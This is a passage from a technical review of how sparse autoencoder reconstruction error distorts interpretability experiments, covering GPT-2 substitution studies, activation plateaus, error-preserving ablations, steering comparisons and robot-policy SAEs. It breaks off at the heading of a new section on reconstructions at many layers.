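Normalisation is the simplest reason a small error can have a large effect. Each attention and MLP block in a model like GPT-2 first rescales its input to a standard length, so the block responds mainly to the activation's direction. An error of length 0.5 at right angles to the activation changes its direction by 8 degrees if the activation has length 3.6, but by 27 degrees if it has length 1. *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) reports this effect in GPT-2 Large, where the normalisation step was more sensitive at points where the activation was shorter. Normalisation can also spread an error to components that the SAE reproduced perfectly. If the SAE reconstructs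 an activation of (4, 3) as (0, 3), rescaling the reconstruction to the original length of 5 gives (0, 5), which increases the second coordinate by two thirds.

Attention carries the error to other tokens. At each position, an attention head scores that token and all the earlier ones, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that determine how much the head reads from each. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. A reconstruction error that lowers the first score by 1.5 changes the weights to 0.38 and 0.62, so the head reads mostly from the second token instead of the first. Even if the weights stay the same, the head still reads from activations that contain the error.

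MLP neurons have thresholds, which can absorb or amplify an error. A neuron that computes max(0, 10x₃ − 4) outputs 1 when x₃ = 0.5 and 0 when x₃ = 0. Based on the gradient at x₃ = 0.5, setting x₃ to 0 should lower the output by 5, but the output falls by only 1. When x₃ = 0.3, the neuron is off and its gradient is zero, so the linear estimate predicts no effect from any error. That is correct if x₃ drops to 0, but an error of +0.5 would raise x₃ to 0.8 and the output to 4. GPT-2's neurons have smoother thresholds but behave in broadly the same way.

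These effects are worst when the researcher replaces the residual stream, because it is the only route that carries the earlier layers' results forward at that token position. Replacing it halfway through the 12 layers of GPT-2 small puts the error into the input of the six attention blocks and six MLP blocks that follow, and of the final step that computes the logits. Later layers can still retrieve information from other positions through attention, but if the researcher replaces the activations at every position, that information comes from reconstructions too.

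### Reconstructions against random errors

None of this proves that SAE errors are more harmful than random ones. Gurnee (2024) tested this on GPT-2 small, and *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) later repeated the experiment. The SAEs reconstructed the residual stream, had 32 latents for each of its dimensions, and used an L1 penalty instead of top-k.

Gurnee replaced each activation x with the SAE's reconstruction and, in a separate run, with a random vector at the same distance from x. Over 2 million tokens, in passages of 128 tokens, the reconstruction produced 2.2 to 4.5 times the KL divergence that the random vector did, depending on the layer, and raised cross-entropy loss by 2 to 4 times as much. The gap appeared at every layer and across the whole distribution of tokens, so a few extreme tokens could not account for it.

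An L1 penalty makes reconstructions too short, so Gurnee tested whether their length caused the change in output. Changing the length of x to that of x̂ while keeping its direction produced almost no KL divergence. Stretching x̂ to the length of x slightly increased both the squared error and the KL divergence. The change in output therefore came from the direction of the reconstruction. The small effect of length alone is unsurprising, since every later block rescales its input.

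The length controls don't rule out the L1 penalty as a cause. The penalty shrinks weak latents by a larger proportion than strong ones, which changes the reconstruction's direction as well as its length. Rescaling the whole vector can't correct the direction.

Another possible cause is that errors build up over a passage. An SAE may make similar errors on many tokens, and these could reinforce one another, while independent random errors would partly cancel. To test this, Gurnee substituted at only one position, token 32, and measured the KL divergence there and on the following tokens, averaged over 16,000 passages. The divergence fell for every kind of substitution, but the SAE's reconstruction still produced more than twice as much as the random vector at token 32 and, except when the substitution was at layer 11, at the next token. The gap can therefore occur without correlated errors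 across tokens. The effect on later tokens also confirms that attention carries the error forward.

The effect of reconstruction error varied widely between tokens. Gurnee took a single position in each of several passages, drew 500 random vectors for each position, and compared their effects on the output with that of the reconstruction. Many reconstructions changed the output about as much as an average random vector, and many others changed it far more. The gap between the reconstruction's effect and the random average was no larger for rare tokens than for common ones. The best predictor Gurnee found for a token's gap at one layer was its gap at other layers, which suggests that some tokens are consistently hard for SAEs to represent faithfully in their context.

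For SAEs trained on the attention layers of GPT-2 small, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7, and the change in length explained more of the difference.

Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, and that reducing the squared error further might not make them more faithful to the model. But Gurnee also listed several other possible explanations, including that some features are active on most tokens, that some features are not directions at all, that the SAEs were trained too little, and that random noise is a bad baseline.

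### Is random noise a fair baseline?

Gurnee's random errors were *isotropic*, meaning they were equally likely to point in any direction. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and changes in directions where activations hardly vary may have little effect on the later layers.

Suppose that activations occupy only half of the dimensions and the other half has no effect on the model's output. Isotropic noise has half of its squared length in the unused half, while the SAE's error has none there because both x and the learned decoder directions lie in the occupied half. If the output is equally sensitive to every direction in the occupied half, the quadratic formula predicts twice as much KL divergence from the SAE's error as from the noise, even though there is nothing unusual about the error. By the same reasoning, a ratio of 4.5 would require the output to depend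 on only about 170 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found that isotropic directions were an unusually mild test. GPT-2 small reacted much more strongly when they perturbed an activation towards a synthetic one, drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, and more strongly still when they perturbed it towards a real activation from unrelated text. They called these *sensitive directions* and proposed that the model was sensitive to them because they were made of a limited number of its features.

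Lee and Heimersheim then found a flaw in this comparison. The direction from x towards another activation y is y − x, so moving along it also subtracts part of x. That removes features the model is using at that token, which an SAE error doesn't necessarily do. Lee and Heimersheim replaced these directions with *mixtures*, which are differences between two activations unrelated to x. Mixtures of real activations had almost the same effect as mixtures of synthetic activations with the same covariance. Most of the model's special sensitivity to directions towards real activations had apparently come from subtracting x. Heimersheim later expressed less confidence in the original result.

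Lee and Heimersheim also repeated Gurnee's experiment on about 2 million tokens, with several sets of SAEs. Reconstructions still did much more damage than isotropic noise, but generally about as much as mixtures of the same length. At layer 6, SAEs with a range of sparsity levels gave nearly the same KL divergence as the covariance-matched mixtures. The agreement varied considerably between layers, and they did not explain why. Engels and colleagues say Gurnee's effect disappears with the new baseline, a somewhat stronger claim than these results support.

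This reply weakens the claim that SAE errors are unusual, but those errors still change the output just as much. A mixture adds a scaled difference between two unrelated tokens' activations, and we wouldn't expect that to be harmless. The comparison mainly shows that isotropic noise underestimates how much an error of a given length usually changes the output.

It is also unclear whether the SAE's error on each token tends to distort the information the model needs on that token. A researcher could test this by swapping errors between tokens, rescaling each to the length of the error it replaces. The swapped errors would favour the same directions overall but be unrelated to the tokens they were added to. If they did less damage, the original error would be harmful partly because of what it removes from that particular activation. Neither Gurnee nor Lee and Heimersheim ran this test, so the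 agreement on average at layer 6 could still hide such a difference.

### Activation plateaus

Language models can tolerate small errors in their activations to some extent. If they could do so in every direction, the direction of the SAE's error would hardly matter. Heimersheim and Mendel ran GPT-2 small on 10-token passages and rotated the last token's activation in random directions at an early layer. In their example, the KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, then rose. They call the flat part an *activation plateau*. When they started from a synthetic activation with realistic mean and covariance, the KL divergence rose immediately.

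Their proposed explanation is error correction. Thresholds in the MLP blocks could remove the interference between features in superposition, along with other small disturbances.

A mechanism that ignores small changes in each feature might protect against random noise but not against a missing feature. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.036 with any given feature direction, so a random error of length 10 changes the reading of each feature by about 0.36. If the SAE instead drops a single feature with value 10, the reading of that feature changes by 10. Ignoring changes below 1 would remove almost all of the random error but not the error from the missing feature. If SAE errors consist largely of a few missing or wrongly valued features, we would expect them to change the output more than random noise of the same length. Gurnee's result is consistent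 with this, but we would expect the same result from the uneven spread of activations.

The quadratic formula is also less useful when there is a plateau, because F describes the output's sensitivity at x, in the flat part, and is a poor guide to the effect of an error large enough to cross the edge. Some SAE errors may be that large. In Ohagwu's check on three models, the average cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions on Pythia-410M was 0.81 at k = 8 and 0.90 at k = 64, or angles of about 36 and 26 degrees. These angles are not directly comparable with the 40 degrees in GPT-2 small, which was for random directions at another layer. Heimersheim and Mendel also rotated only one token's activation, whereas full substitution usually changes every position.

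Shinkle and Heimersheim studied how plateaus form in GPT-2 Large, using pairs of prompts that differed only in the last token, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". They gradually moved that token's activation from its value in the first prompt to its value in the second. For some pairs, the output changed steadily. For others, it stayed close to the first prompt's output, switched abruptly, and then stayed close to the second's. These plateaus became flatter and their boundaries sharper as more layers processed the activation.

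The plateaus came mainly from the MLP blocks. Holding the MLP outputs fixed removed them completely, while holding the attention outputs fixed changed little. The plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without the normalisation step, although its developers had fine-tuned that version from a model that had one. The Jacobians of the MLP blocks became larger at the boundaries, and Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest that these increases roughly multiply from layer to layer. An error that moves an activation towards a boundary could then grow as it passes through the layers, while a larger error that stays within the plateau shrinks.

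*Characterizing stable regions* (2024) reports that the stable regions of the residual stream, or plateaus, appear to be much larger than the regions in which no neuron crosses its threshold. Many neurons can therefore switch on or off before the output changes much.

Plateaus also occur in models other than GPT-2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested six newer models with up to 9 billion parameters. They rotated an early activation towards a chosen direction and recorded the angle at which the later activations had changed by a set amount. When they measured the response by KL divergence, the most and least responsive directions differed by a factor of up to about 70.

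To test whether the models were especially sensitive to individual features, they also compared rotations towards a single candidate feature with rotations towards a mixture of two, and summarised the results with an exponent p. If p = 2, the response follows a quadratic formula, like the one with F, and rotating towards a mixture of two perpendicular, equally sensitive directions has the same effect as rotating towards either one. If p is greater than 2, the model tolerates a larger perturbation towards the mixture than towards either feature alone. The difference matters because a quadratic formula can have at most d independent sensitive directions, while superposition requires more than d features.

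For directions constructed from pairs of prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", p averaged about 2.3. For the decoder directions of an SAE on Gemma 2 9B, p was smaller but still above 2. Random directions and the directions of greatest variance gave about 2. This is evidence that error correction favours feature directions, but the effect is small. At p = 2.3, a perturbation split equally between two equally sensitive directions has to be only about 5% larger than one along either direction alone to have the same effect. The SAE result also comes from just 33 of the most active latents in one SAE.

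*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) found that synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as natural ones don't fully reproduce their behaviour. The study compared the two kinds in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Natural activations usually grew in length as they passed through a block of layers, while synthetic ones tended to shrink at many layers. At the best layer of each model, this difference separated the two kinds almost perfectly. After several more layers, the synthetic activations began to grow at close to the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the model moving them back towards natural regions.

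Reconstructions might undergo the same correction, but Finlayson and colleagues did not test them. Even if this happens, the correction might not restore the original prediction. The researchers also found that natural activations lie in separate basins, and that between these basins, the layers push nearby activations apart. If a reconstruction falls into a neighbouring basin, later layers could turn it into an ordinary activation with a different meaning.

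An experiment on GPT-2 suggests that reconstructions keep much of the behaviour of real activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) perturbed activations towards other real activations and towards the SAE reconstructions of those other activations. It reports almost identical results for the two, except that the abrupt change in output came slightly later on the way to a reconstruction. The paper interprets this delay as a sign that some information was lost. The experiment tested where the output starts to change, so it doesn't show how much the prediction suffers when a reconstruction replaces its own original.

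### What top-k SAEs add

Gurnee's ratio of 2.2 to 4.5 may not apply to top-k SAEs, which avoid the systematic shrinkage. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* also suggests that ReLU SAEs may learn features less faithful to the model than those of top-k SAEs. Both points fit Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that top-k SAEs on GPT-2 small did less damage than other types at the same squared error. But the uneven spread of activations doesn't depend on the SAE's design, so we should still expect top-k errors to do more damage than isotropic noise.

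The recent top-k results don't show how much the damage from reconstruction errors differs from the damage from random errors of equal length. Ohagwu measured the damage from top-k reconstructions in 2026 but did not make this comparison. Engels and colleagues included top-k SAEs in their study of errors, but their substitution test compared the linear and nonlinear parts of the error with each other.

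A different kind of test is to see whether squared error and KL divergence rank SAEs in the same order. *ScopeSAE* (2026) gives both for five designs at k = 64:

| Design | Normalised squared error | KL divergence, on the paper's scale |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.13 | 109 |
| RouteSAE | 0.17 | 83 |
| ScopeSAE | 0.24 | 495 |
| ReLU | 0.36 | 651 |
| Gated | 0.36 | 659 |

Squared error and KL divergence give broadly similar rankings of SAE designs, but they differ on which design is best. The TopK SAE had 24% less squared error than RouteSAE but 31% more KL divergence, which means it changed the model's predictions more. According to the paper, the ordering was the same at every level of sparsity.

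ScopeSAE's reconstructions changed the model's predictions substantially but slightly lowered the cross-entropy loss, so it matters which measure we use. According to the paper, the SAE makes the predictions sharper by discarding components that don't help to predict the next token. KL divergence measures any difference from the original predictions, including an improvement. A lower loss is useful if the aim is better predictions, but a researcher who wants to know how the original model computes its output still has to explain why the altered model's output is so different.

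## When does reconstruction error outweigh the effect of the feature being tested?

Researchers often test whether a model uses a feature by changing the matching latent. They may *ablate* the latent, which means setting its value to zero, or *steer* with it, which usually means raising its value, and then measure how some output m changes. If they also pass the decoded vector to the later layers in place of x, the measurement combines two changes. Writing x̂′ for the reconstruction after the edit,

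m(x̂′) − m(x) = [m(x̂) − m(x)] + [m(x̂′) − m(x̂)]

The first bracket is the effect of discarding the reconstruction error e. It would be the same if the researcher had changed a different latent or none. The second bracket is the effect of the edit, but in a model that already runs on x̂.

### Ablating one latent

In the three-number example, x = (3, 2, 0.5), the reconstruction is (3, 2, 0), and the later layers compute m = 0.2x₁ + 4x₃, which is 2.6 on x. Substituting the unedited reconstruction lowers m to 0.6. Ablating latent 1 as well changes the substituted vector to (0, 2, 0) and lowers m to 0. The reconstruction error therefore causes 2.0 of the 2.6 drop, and the ablation causes only 0.6. A researcher who compared the ablated result only with the original output could wrongly attribute the whole drop to latent 1.

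An error-preserving edit passes x + x̂′ − x̂ to the later layers instead. Here that vector is (0, 2, 0.5), and m changes by −0.6, from 2.6 to 2.0. The error contributes nothing to this change.

For small changes, discarding the error changes m by about −g · e, where g is the gradient of m at x, and ablating latent j changes it by about −z_j (g · d_j). The error therefore outweighs the ablation when

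|g · e| > z_j |g · d_j|

Reconstruction error is likely to outweigh the feature's effect when the latent has a small value or the output barely depends on the latent's direction. This is also likely at layers where later computation is sensitive to the directions in the error.

A lower k makes the problem worse for any given latent, because the error e is longer. But raising k may not help with a typical latent, because it spreads the reconstruction over more latents. In the GPT-4 fit by Gao and colleagues, the unexplained variance at 16 million latents was 30% for k = 32 and 23% for k = 128. If the active latents were perpendicular and shared the explained part equally, the squared length of the error would be about 14 times that of one latent's contribution at k = 32, and about 38 times at k = 128.

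### When subtracting a baseline fails

A researcher who has already used full substitution can also run the model on the unedited reconstruction and subtract that result from the edited one. This isolates the second bracket and gives the right answer in the example, −0.6, because m is linear. If the later layers contain a threshold, the same edit can have different effects on x and on x̂.

Suppose that the output passes through one more step, max(0, m − 1), or alternatively through max(0, 1 − m):

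| Vector passed to the later layers | m | max(0, m − 1) | max(0, 1 − m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, x | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Reconstruction, x̂ | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Edited reconstruction, x̂′ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Error-preserving edit, x + x̂′ − x̂ | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

With max(0, m − 1), the reconstruction error has already pushed the output to zero, so the ablation has no effect in the substituted model, although it lowers the output by 0.6 in the original. With max(0, 1 − m), the ablation raises the output by 0.6 in the substituted model and has no effect in the original. Subtracting the baseline can therefore hide a real effect or produce one that the original model doesn't have.

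More generally, let δ = x̂′ − x̂ be the change that the edit makes. To second order, its effect on x and its effect on x̂ differ by

δᵀ(∇²m)e

where ∇²m is the matrix of second derivatives of m. The difference vanishes if m is linear, and it grows with the length of both the edit and the error.

KL divergence can exaggerate the effect of an ablation even without a threshold. If m is again the gap between the logits of two possible next tokens, substituting x̂′ gives a KL divergence of 0.44, compared with 0.23 for x̂. Subtracting attributes 0.21 to the ablation, but the error-preserving edit gives only 0.014, about a fifteenth as much. Because KL divergence is roughly quadratic in the change in m, the ablation's shift of −0.6 adds far more to it after the reconstruction's shift of −2.0 than it would alone.

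### Keeping the error in practice

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, give the confound as their reason for not decoding edited latents directly. They change latents in models that process images and then turn the edited activations back into pictures, to see what each latent represents. With full substitution, a change in the picture could come from any part of the reconstruction error. Gu and colleagues therefore scale the value of latent j by a factor γ and use

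x + (γ − 1) z_j d_j

Because the decoder is linear, this is the same as x + x̂′ − x̂. The researcher needs the encoder to find z_j but doesn't have to compute a full reconstruction. Setting γ = 0 ablates the latent.

Some steering studies do replace the activation x with the decoded vector. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared several ways to make language models mention a topic, such as coffee or yoga, in response to 210 open-ended prompts. For SAEs, they set the chosen latent to a multiple of the largest active value, decoded the result and passed it on in place of x. For steering vectors and linear probes, they added a direction to x without otherwise changing it.

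Bhalla and colleagues measured the strength of each intervention by its normalised edit distance, ‖x̂′ − x‖ / ‖x‖. They note that this distance has a minimum above zero for SAEs, because reconstruction alone changes the activation. Part of the distance they record for an SAE therefore comes from reconstruction error and is unrelated to the topic.

How much reconstruction error matters depends on the outcome being measured. It is unlikely to make a model mention yoga, so it can't easily explain a successful intervention. But it can make the text less coherent, and Bhalla and colleagues judged each method partly by how coherent the text remained at a given success rate. Their comparison counts reconstruction damage against the SAEs but not against the steering vectors, whereas *AxBench* adds the error back. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the SAEs' weak results to inaccurate latent labels.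 For example, a latent labelled as references to coffee sometimes responded to beans. Inaccurate labels and reconstruction error could both contribute to the weak results.

Someone who plans to use the substituted model would want to measure the combined effect of the reconstruction error and the change to the feature, because users would experience the damage from both. But to make a claim about what a latent does in the original model, researchers have to separate out the reconstruction error.

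### Which controls rule out what

Keeping the error removes one alternative explanation. An edit might still change the output simply because it disturbs the activation, whichever latent the researcher chose. The usual controls address different explanations:

| Control | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Run the model on x̂ with no edit | Discarding e causes the change |
| Edit randomly chosen latents | Editing almost any latent has this effect |
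| Move x by the same distance in another direction | The size of the edit causes the change |

A full-substitution experiment needs all three, and an error-preserving experiment needs at least the last two. A reconstruction-only run is still useful alongside error-preserving edits because it shows how much the model relies on information that the latents don't capture.

Random latents are a weak control if they are rarely active. Ablating an inactive latent changes nothing, so a strongly active latent will seem important by comparison even if its direction is unimportant. Making the control edit the same size as the tested edit avoids this problem.

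### Robot policies

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, ran reconstruction-only tests and then error-preserving edits on the same two vision-language-action policies, OpenVLA and π0.5. These policies take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot. Jin and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 64 active latents and recorded how often the robot completed simulated tasks from LIBERO, such as putting a bowl on a stove.

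| Policy and layer | Explained variance | Success with x | Success with x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 0.911 | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 0.999 | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 0.998 | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 0.995 | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5, vision-language part, four layers | 0.963 to 0.996 | 96.8% | 95.8% to 97.8% |
| π0.5, action part, four layers | 0.959 to 0.997 | 96.4% | 95.8% to 97.2% |

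At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the SAE left only 0.1% of the variance unexplained, yet the robot never completed a task when the reconstructions replaced the activations. In π0.5, SAEs that left up to 4% unexplained did almost no harm. The damage at layer 31 of OpenVLA wasn't limited to one training run. When Jin and colleagues trained three SAEs from different random seeds for one group of tasks, success averaged 32% with the reconstructions and 76% with the original activations.

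They attribute the difference between the policies to how they produce movements. OpenVLA outputs each action as seven tokens, each with 256 possible values, so a small error can change which value is output. The changed movement then affects the next camera image. In a typical failure, the robot almost stops moving, the image stays the same, and the policy keeps outputting the same tiny movement. π0.5 outputs continuous movements in longer stretches. The explanation is plausible, but the policies also differ in other ways, and the reconstruction-only runs don't isolate the effect of how they produce movements.

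To choose which latents to edit, Jin and colleagues looked for ones whose values changed at key moments in the robot's movement, such as a grasp or a release. They took the top five at layer 31 of OpenVLA and ablated each one separately, keeping the reconstruction error term. Success fell by 19.2 percentage points on average, and the top three latents accounted for nearly all of this drop. Ablating random latents raised success by 0.7 points. Ablating latents chosen for a high average value instead of their timing lowered success by only 4 to 5 points.

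At the same layer, discarding the error lowers success by 33.2 points, so with full substitution this loss would have exceeded the average effect of even the best group of latents. At the three earlier layers, success on the reconstruction was already at or near zero, so with full substitution an ablation could have lowered it little or not at all. Subtracting the baseline wouldn't solve this problem, which also arises in the max(0, m − 1) example.

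In the action part of π0.5, by contrast, substituting the reconstruction changed the success rate by less than a point, while ablating one highly ranked latent usually reduced it to zero or close to it. Reconstruction error therefore hardly affects the result there, whichever protocol the researcher uses.

The vision-language part falls in between. Most of its highly ranked latents changed success by less than 3 points, while substitution alone changed it by up to 1 point in either direction. With effects that small, discarding the error could noticeably distort the comparison between latents.

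An SAE placed where reconstruction does less damage may also have latents that matter less to the model. On one group of OpenVLA tasks, Jin and colleagues compared an SAE on the residual stream at layer 31 with one on the output of that layer's MLP block. The robot succeeded 67% of the time with the residual-stream reconstruction and 83% with the MLP reconstruction. But ablating the top latents also had less effect with the MLP SAE, where success fell to 75%, than with the residual-stream SAE, where it fell to 52%.

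### What the matched-size edits showed

Jin and colleagues also tested edits of equal length in different directions on 20 tasks. They reduced one selected latent to 60% of its value and measured how far this moved the activation at each step. They then moved the activation the same distance along other directions, including a single coordinate of the activation, a high-variance direction found by principal component analysis (PCA), and a direction drawn from a random set.

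| Edit | Success, OpenVLA layer 31 | Success, π0.5 action part, layer 17 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 99.0% |
| Selected latent | 72.5% | 77.0% |
| PCA direction | 73.0% | 79.5% |
| Single coordinate | 71.0% | 83.0% |
| Direction from a random set | 70.5% | 89.0% |

In π0.5, the selected latent reduced success by 22 points, and the direction from the random set reduced it by 10. Almost half of the latent's effect might therefore come from moving the activation that far in nearly any direction. The PCA direction reduced success almost as much as the latent did, and their confidence intervals overlap.

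Jin and colleagues picked the direction from each set that best tracked the key moments in the movement. The comparison therefore tests whether the SAE's directions are better than others selected in the same way. In π0.5, they were only slightly better than the best alternative.

In OpenVLA, none of the edits had a measurable effect, apparently because reducing a latent to 60% was too mild. We therefore can't use this comparison to determine whether the earlier drop of 19.2 points was specific to the latents' directions. The random latents in that experiment may have had smaller values than the selected ones, in which case ablating them would also have moved the activation less.

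A control can also overturn a positive result. Jin and colleagues raised one latent in π0.5 to 1.5 times its value while the robot lifted a milk carton, and the carton rose higher than without the edit. But raising a random latent by the same factor had at least as large an effect. Another latent passed the same test. Amplifying it made the robot lift a bowl 0.9 cm higher than without an edit and 2.2 cm higher than when they amplified a random latent.

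Even a well-controlled effect doesn't show what the latent represents. When Jin and colleagues ablated OpenVLA latents they had selected for one task, success fell by 17.8 points on that task and 17.3 on another. The latents probably contribute to movements that many tasks share.

### Does the error carry the information?

A reconstruction-only run tests whether x̂ is *sufficient* for a task. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) pairs this with a test of whether x̂ is *necessary*, which removes the reconstruction by replacing x with the average activation plus the error e. If the model can still do the task, e must contain some of the information it uses.

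The experiment used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". The output measure was the difference between the log-probabilities of the two names, which averages about 3.3 in the original model. The interventions were on groups of attention heads that earlier research had identified as responsible for the task.

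The sufficiency score is the output on x̂ as a fraction of the output on x. The necessity score compares the run on the average plus e with a run on the average alone:

necessity = 1 − |m(x̄ + e) − m(x̄)| / |m(x) − m(x̄)|

Here x̄ is the average activation over the task's sentences, and each m is an average over those sentences. A necessity of 1 means that adding e to the average activation restores nothing. In the three-number example, the average activation is zero, so m(x̄ + e) = 2.0 and necessity is 1 − 2.0/2.6 = 0.23. Sufficiency is 0.6/2.6, also 0.23. Both scores are low because most of what determines this output is in the error.

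Makelov and colleagues applied these two tests to SAEs with an L1 penalty. The SAEs they trained on sentences from the task did well on both, but the ones they trained on general web text did not. The error of the web-text SAEs therefore contained information that the task depends on. An ablation experiment with those SAEs could miss a feature because it is in e, even if the experiment handles e correctly.

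To change "Mary" to "John" in an activation, Makelov and colleagues subtract the contribution of one active latent and add that of a latent from a sentence with the other name. The rest of the original activation, including the reconstruction error, stays in place. They then check whether the model predicts the same next token as it would with the real activation from the other sentence. With this single swap, top-k SAEs trained on the task came close to a dictionary built with knowledge of the names, while SAEs with an L1 penalty did clearly worse.

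Makelov and colleagues also controlled for size, because an SAE could in principle have one latent for each combination of names and word order. Swapping that latent would overwrite everything while counting as a small edit. They therefore measured what share of the reconstruction an edit removes. For latent j, with b as the SAE's constant offset, the share is

(z_j d_j) · (x̂ − b) / ‖x̂ − b‖²

In the three-number example, latent 1 has a share of 9/13, or 69%, so ablating it is a large edit even though it changes only one latent. A further control used an SAE whose decoder directions had stayed at their random starting values. It did significantly worse, which is evidence that the learned directions contributed to the result.

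### Predicting an edit's effect

If an edit keeps the error, the model starts from its real activation, and the gradient there should predict the effect of a small change. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested this on four models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, across tasks such as naming a country's capital and simple arithmetic. All their interventions keep the SAE's error. For the ablation of latent j, the prediction on one prompt is

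−Σ z_j (d_j · g)

where the sum runs over token positions and g is the gradient at each position. Guo and colleagues compared this with a more common kind of evidence, a *probe*, which fits a straight line relating the output to how strongly the latent's direction is present at the last token of different prompts.

Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17 to 35%. The probe did worse than guessing partly because it reads only the last token. It therefore predicts no change when the latent is active only at earlier tokens, and Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong.

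The probes also greatly overstated the size of the effects. For latents chosen by one statistical method, the gradient's estimate of a steering effect was typically 3 to 5% of the probe's. Researchers often choose a latent to test because it correlates strongly with a behaviour. If the latent's effect is often 20 or more times smaller than the correlation suggests, discarding the reconstruction error e can easily have a larger effect.

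In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that the statistical method ranked first barely changes this probability. Ablating the one it ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403, although this edit moves the activation only a quarter as far as the first. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their main results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

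The same gradient also gives −g · e, so we can use one backward pass to estimate, before any intervention, whether the error or the edit would have the larger effect. The estimate will usually be less reliable for the error, because the error vector tends to be longer than a single latent's contribution.

### Latents that match a feature and never become active

Sometimes an ablation has no effect under either protocol. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, looked for such cases in a toy model where the true features are known. The model compresses 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions and in practice keeps 22 of them. Bal trained top-k SAEs with 128 latents on the compressed activations and paired each feature with the latent whose decoder direction was most similar, ignoring sign. A pair counted as a match if its cosine similarity was at least 0.90.

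With k = 4, all 22 features had a matching latent, but two of these latents were never active in 500 tests in which the feature was present on its own. Both were nearly perfect matches by the usual geometric measure, with similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998. With k = 13, the SAE was worse overall, and 3 of the 18 matching latents were never active.

The cause in all five cases was a pair of features with opposite directions. The SAE had learned one latent for both, and TopK keeps only positive values, so the latent activated for one feature and never for the other. Ablating the latent when the other feature is present changes nothing, because its value is already zero.

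The decoder direction still works for steering. When Bal set such a latent to a negative value, the output for the missing feature rose by 143 to 310 times the average change in the other outputs. A researcher who relied on ablation would conclude that the latent had nothing to do with this feature, which is the opposite of what steering suggests.

The rates vary between training runs. The abstract's figure of up to 77% comes from an earlier run with k = 13, in which 17 of the 22 best-matching latents were never active. Most of those 17 were below the 0.90 threshold, because that SAE recovered only about a ninth of the features. Retraining with the same settings but a more strictly reproducible procedure gave the 18 matches and 3 inactive latents above.

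Bal also tested a published GPT-2 small SAE on 83 hand-written concepts. Only 7 had a match, even at a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of the 7 matching latents was never active. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in language models.

Before interpreting an ablation that has no effect, a researcher should check that the latent was active on the test inputs. This check requires running only the encoder. If the latent was inactive, any trace of the feature in the activation x must be in the other latents or in the reconstruction error e.

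### What keeping the error can hide

An error-preserving ablation leaves in place whatever part of the feature the SAE failed to capture, so it can hide some or all of the feature's effect. Suppose the encoder in the three-number example gives latent 1 a value of 2 instead of 3. The error is then (1, 0, 0.5), and the error-preserving ablation produces (1, 2, 0.5). The output m falls by 0.4 instead of 0.6. If a later neuron responds only to whether x₁ exceeds 0.5, the ablation doesn't affect that neuron, although removing the feature completely would.

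Full substitution would remove this remainder, but it would also remove everything else in e. Another option is to delete the whole component of x along d₁, which gives (0, 2, 0.5) here. This removes the part of the feature in e that lies along d₁, but when directions overlap, it also removes part of what other features contribute.

The necessity test on GPT-2 small and an experiment on OpenVLA give some evidence that this kind of leftover information exists in practice. Jin and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from OpenVLA's activations whether the robot would succeed. Across the four groups of tasks, balanced accuracy was 0.89 to 0.98 with the original activations and 0.79 to 0.93 with the latents. The gap suggests that the SAE lost relevant information, though a classifier on 32,768 latents is also easier to overfit.

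Large edits cause a different problem, because even an edit that keeps e can produce an activation unlike any that the model normally computes. Guo and colleagues steered with latents at different strengths. When they added as much as the latent's highest observed value, the gradient still predicted the direction of the effect for nearly every latent. At five times that value, the measured effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most latents. The error-preserving formula is equally exact at both strengths, so its exactness doesn't show whether an edit is too large.

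At the highest strengths that Bhalla and colleagues tried, every method made the models repeat themselves. One Gemma 2 continuation, with a yoga latent turned up, repeated the phrase "a sequence that is" until it ended. Such output shows that the model has broken down, which also happened with directions that didn't come from an SAE. The output is weak evidence of how the model uses the latent at normal values.

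The effects of even a moderate edit can accumulate if the researcher applies it at every step. In π0.5, Jin and colleagues ablated a selected latent on tasks that the robot had completed without the edit. The robot still succeeded 71% of the time when they ablated the latent for only the last 30 steps before the expected finish, but 17% of the time when they ablated it throughout. Some of the difference may arise because the latent also matters at other moments, since ablating it in an earlier 30-step window reduced success to 58%. But a long ablation also takes the robot into situations it would rarely meet otherwise, which partly cause the policy's failures there.

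## What happens when reconstructions are used at many layers?

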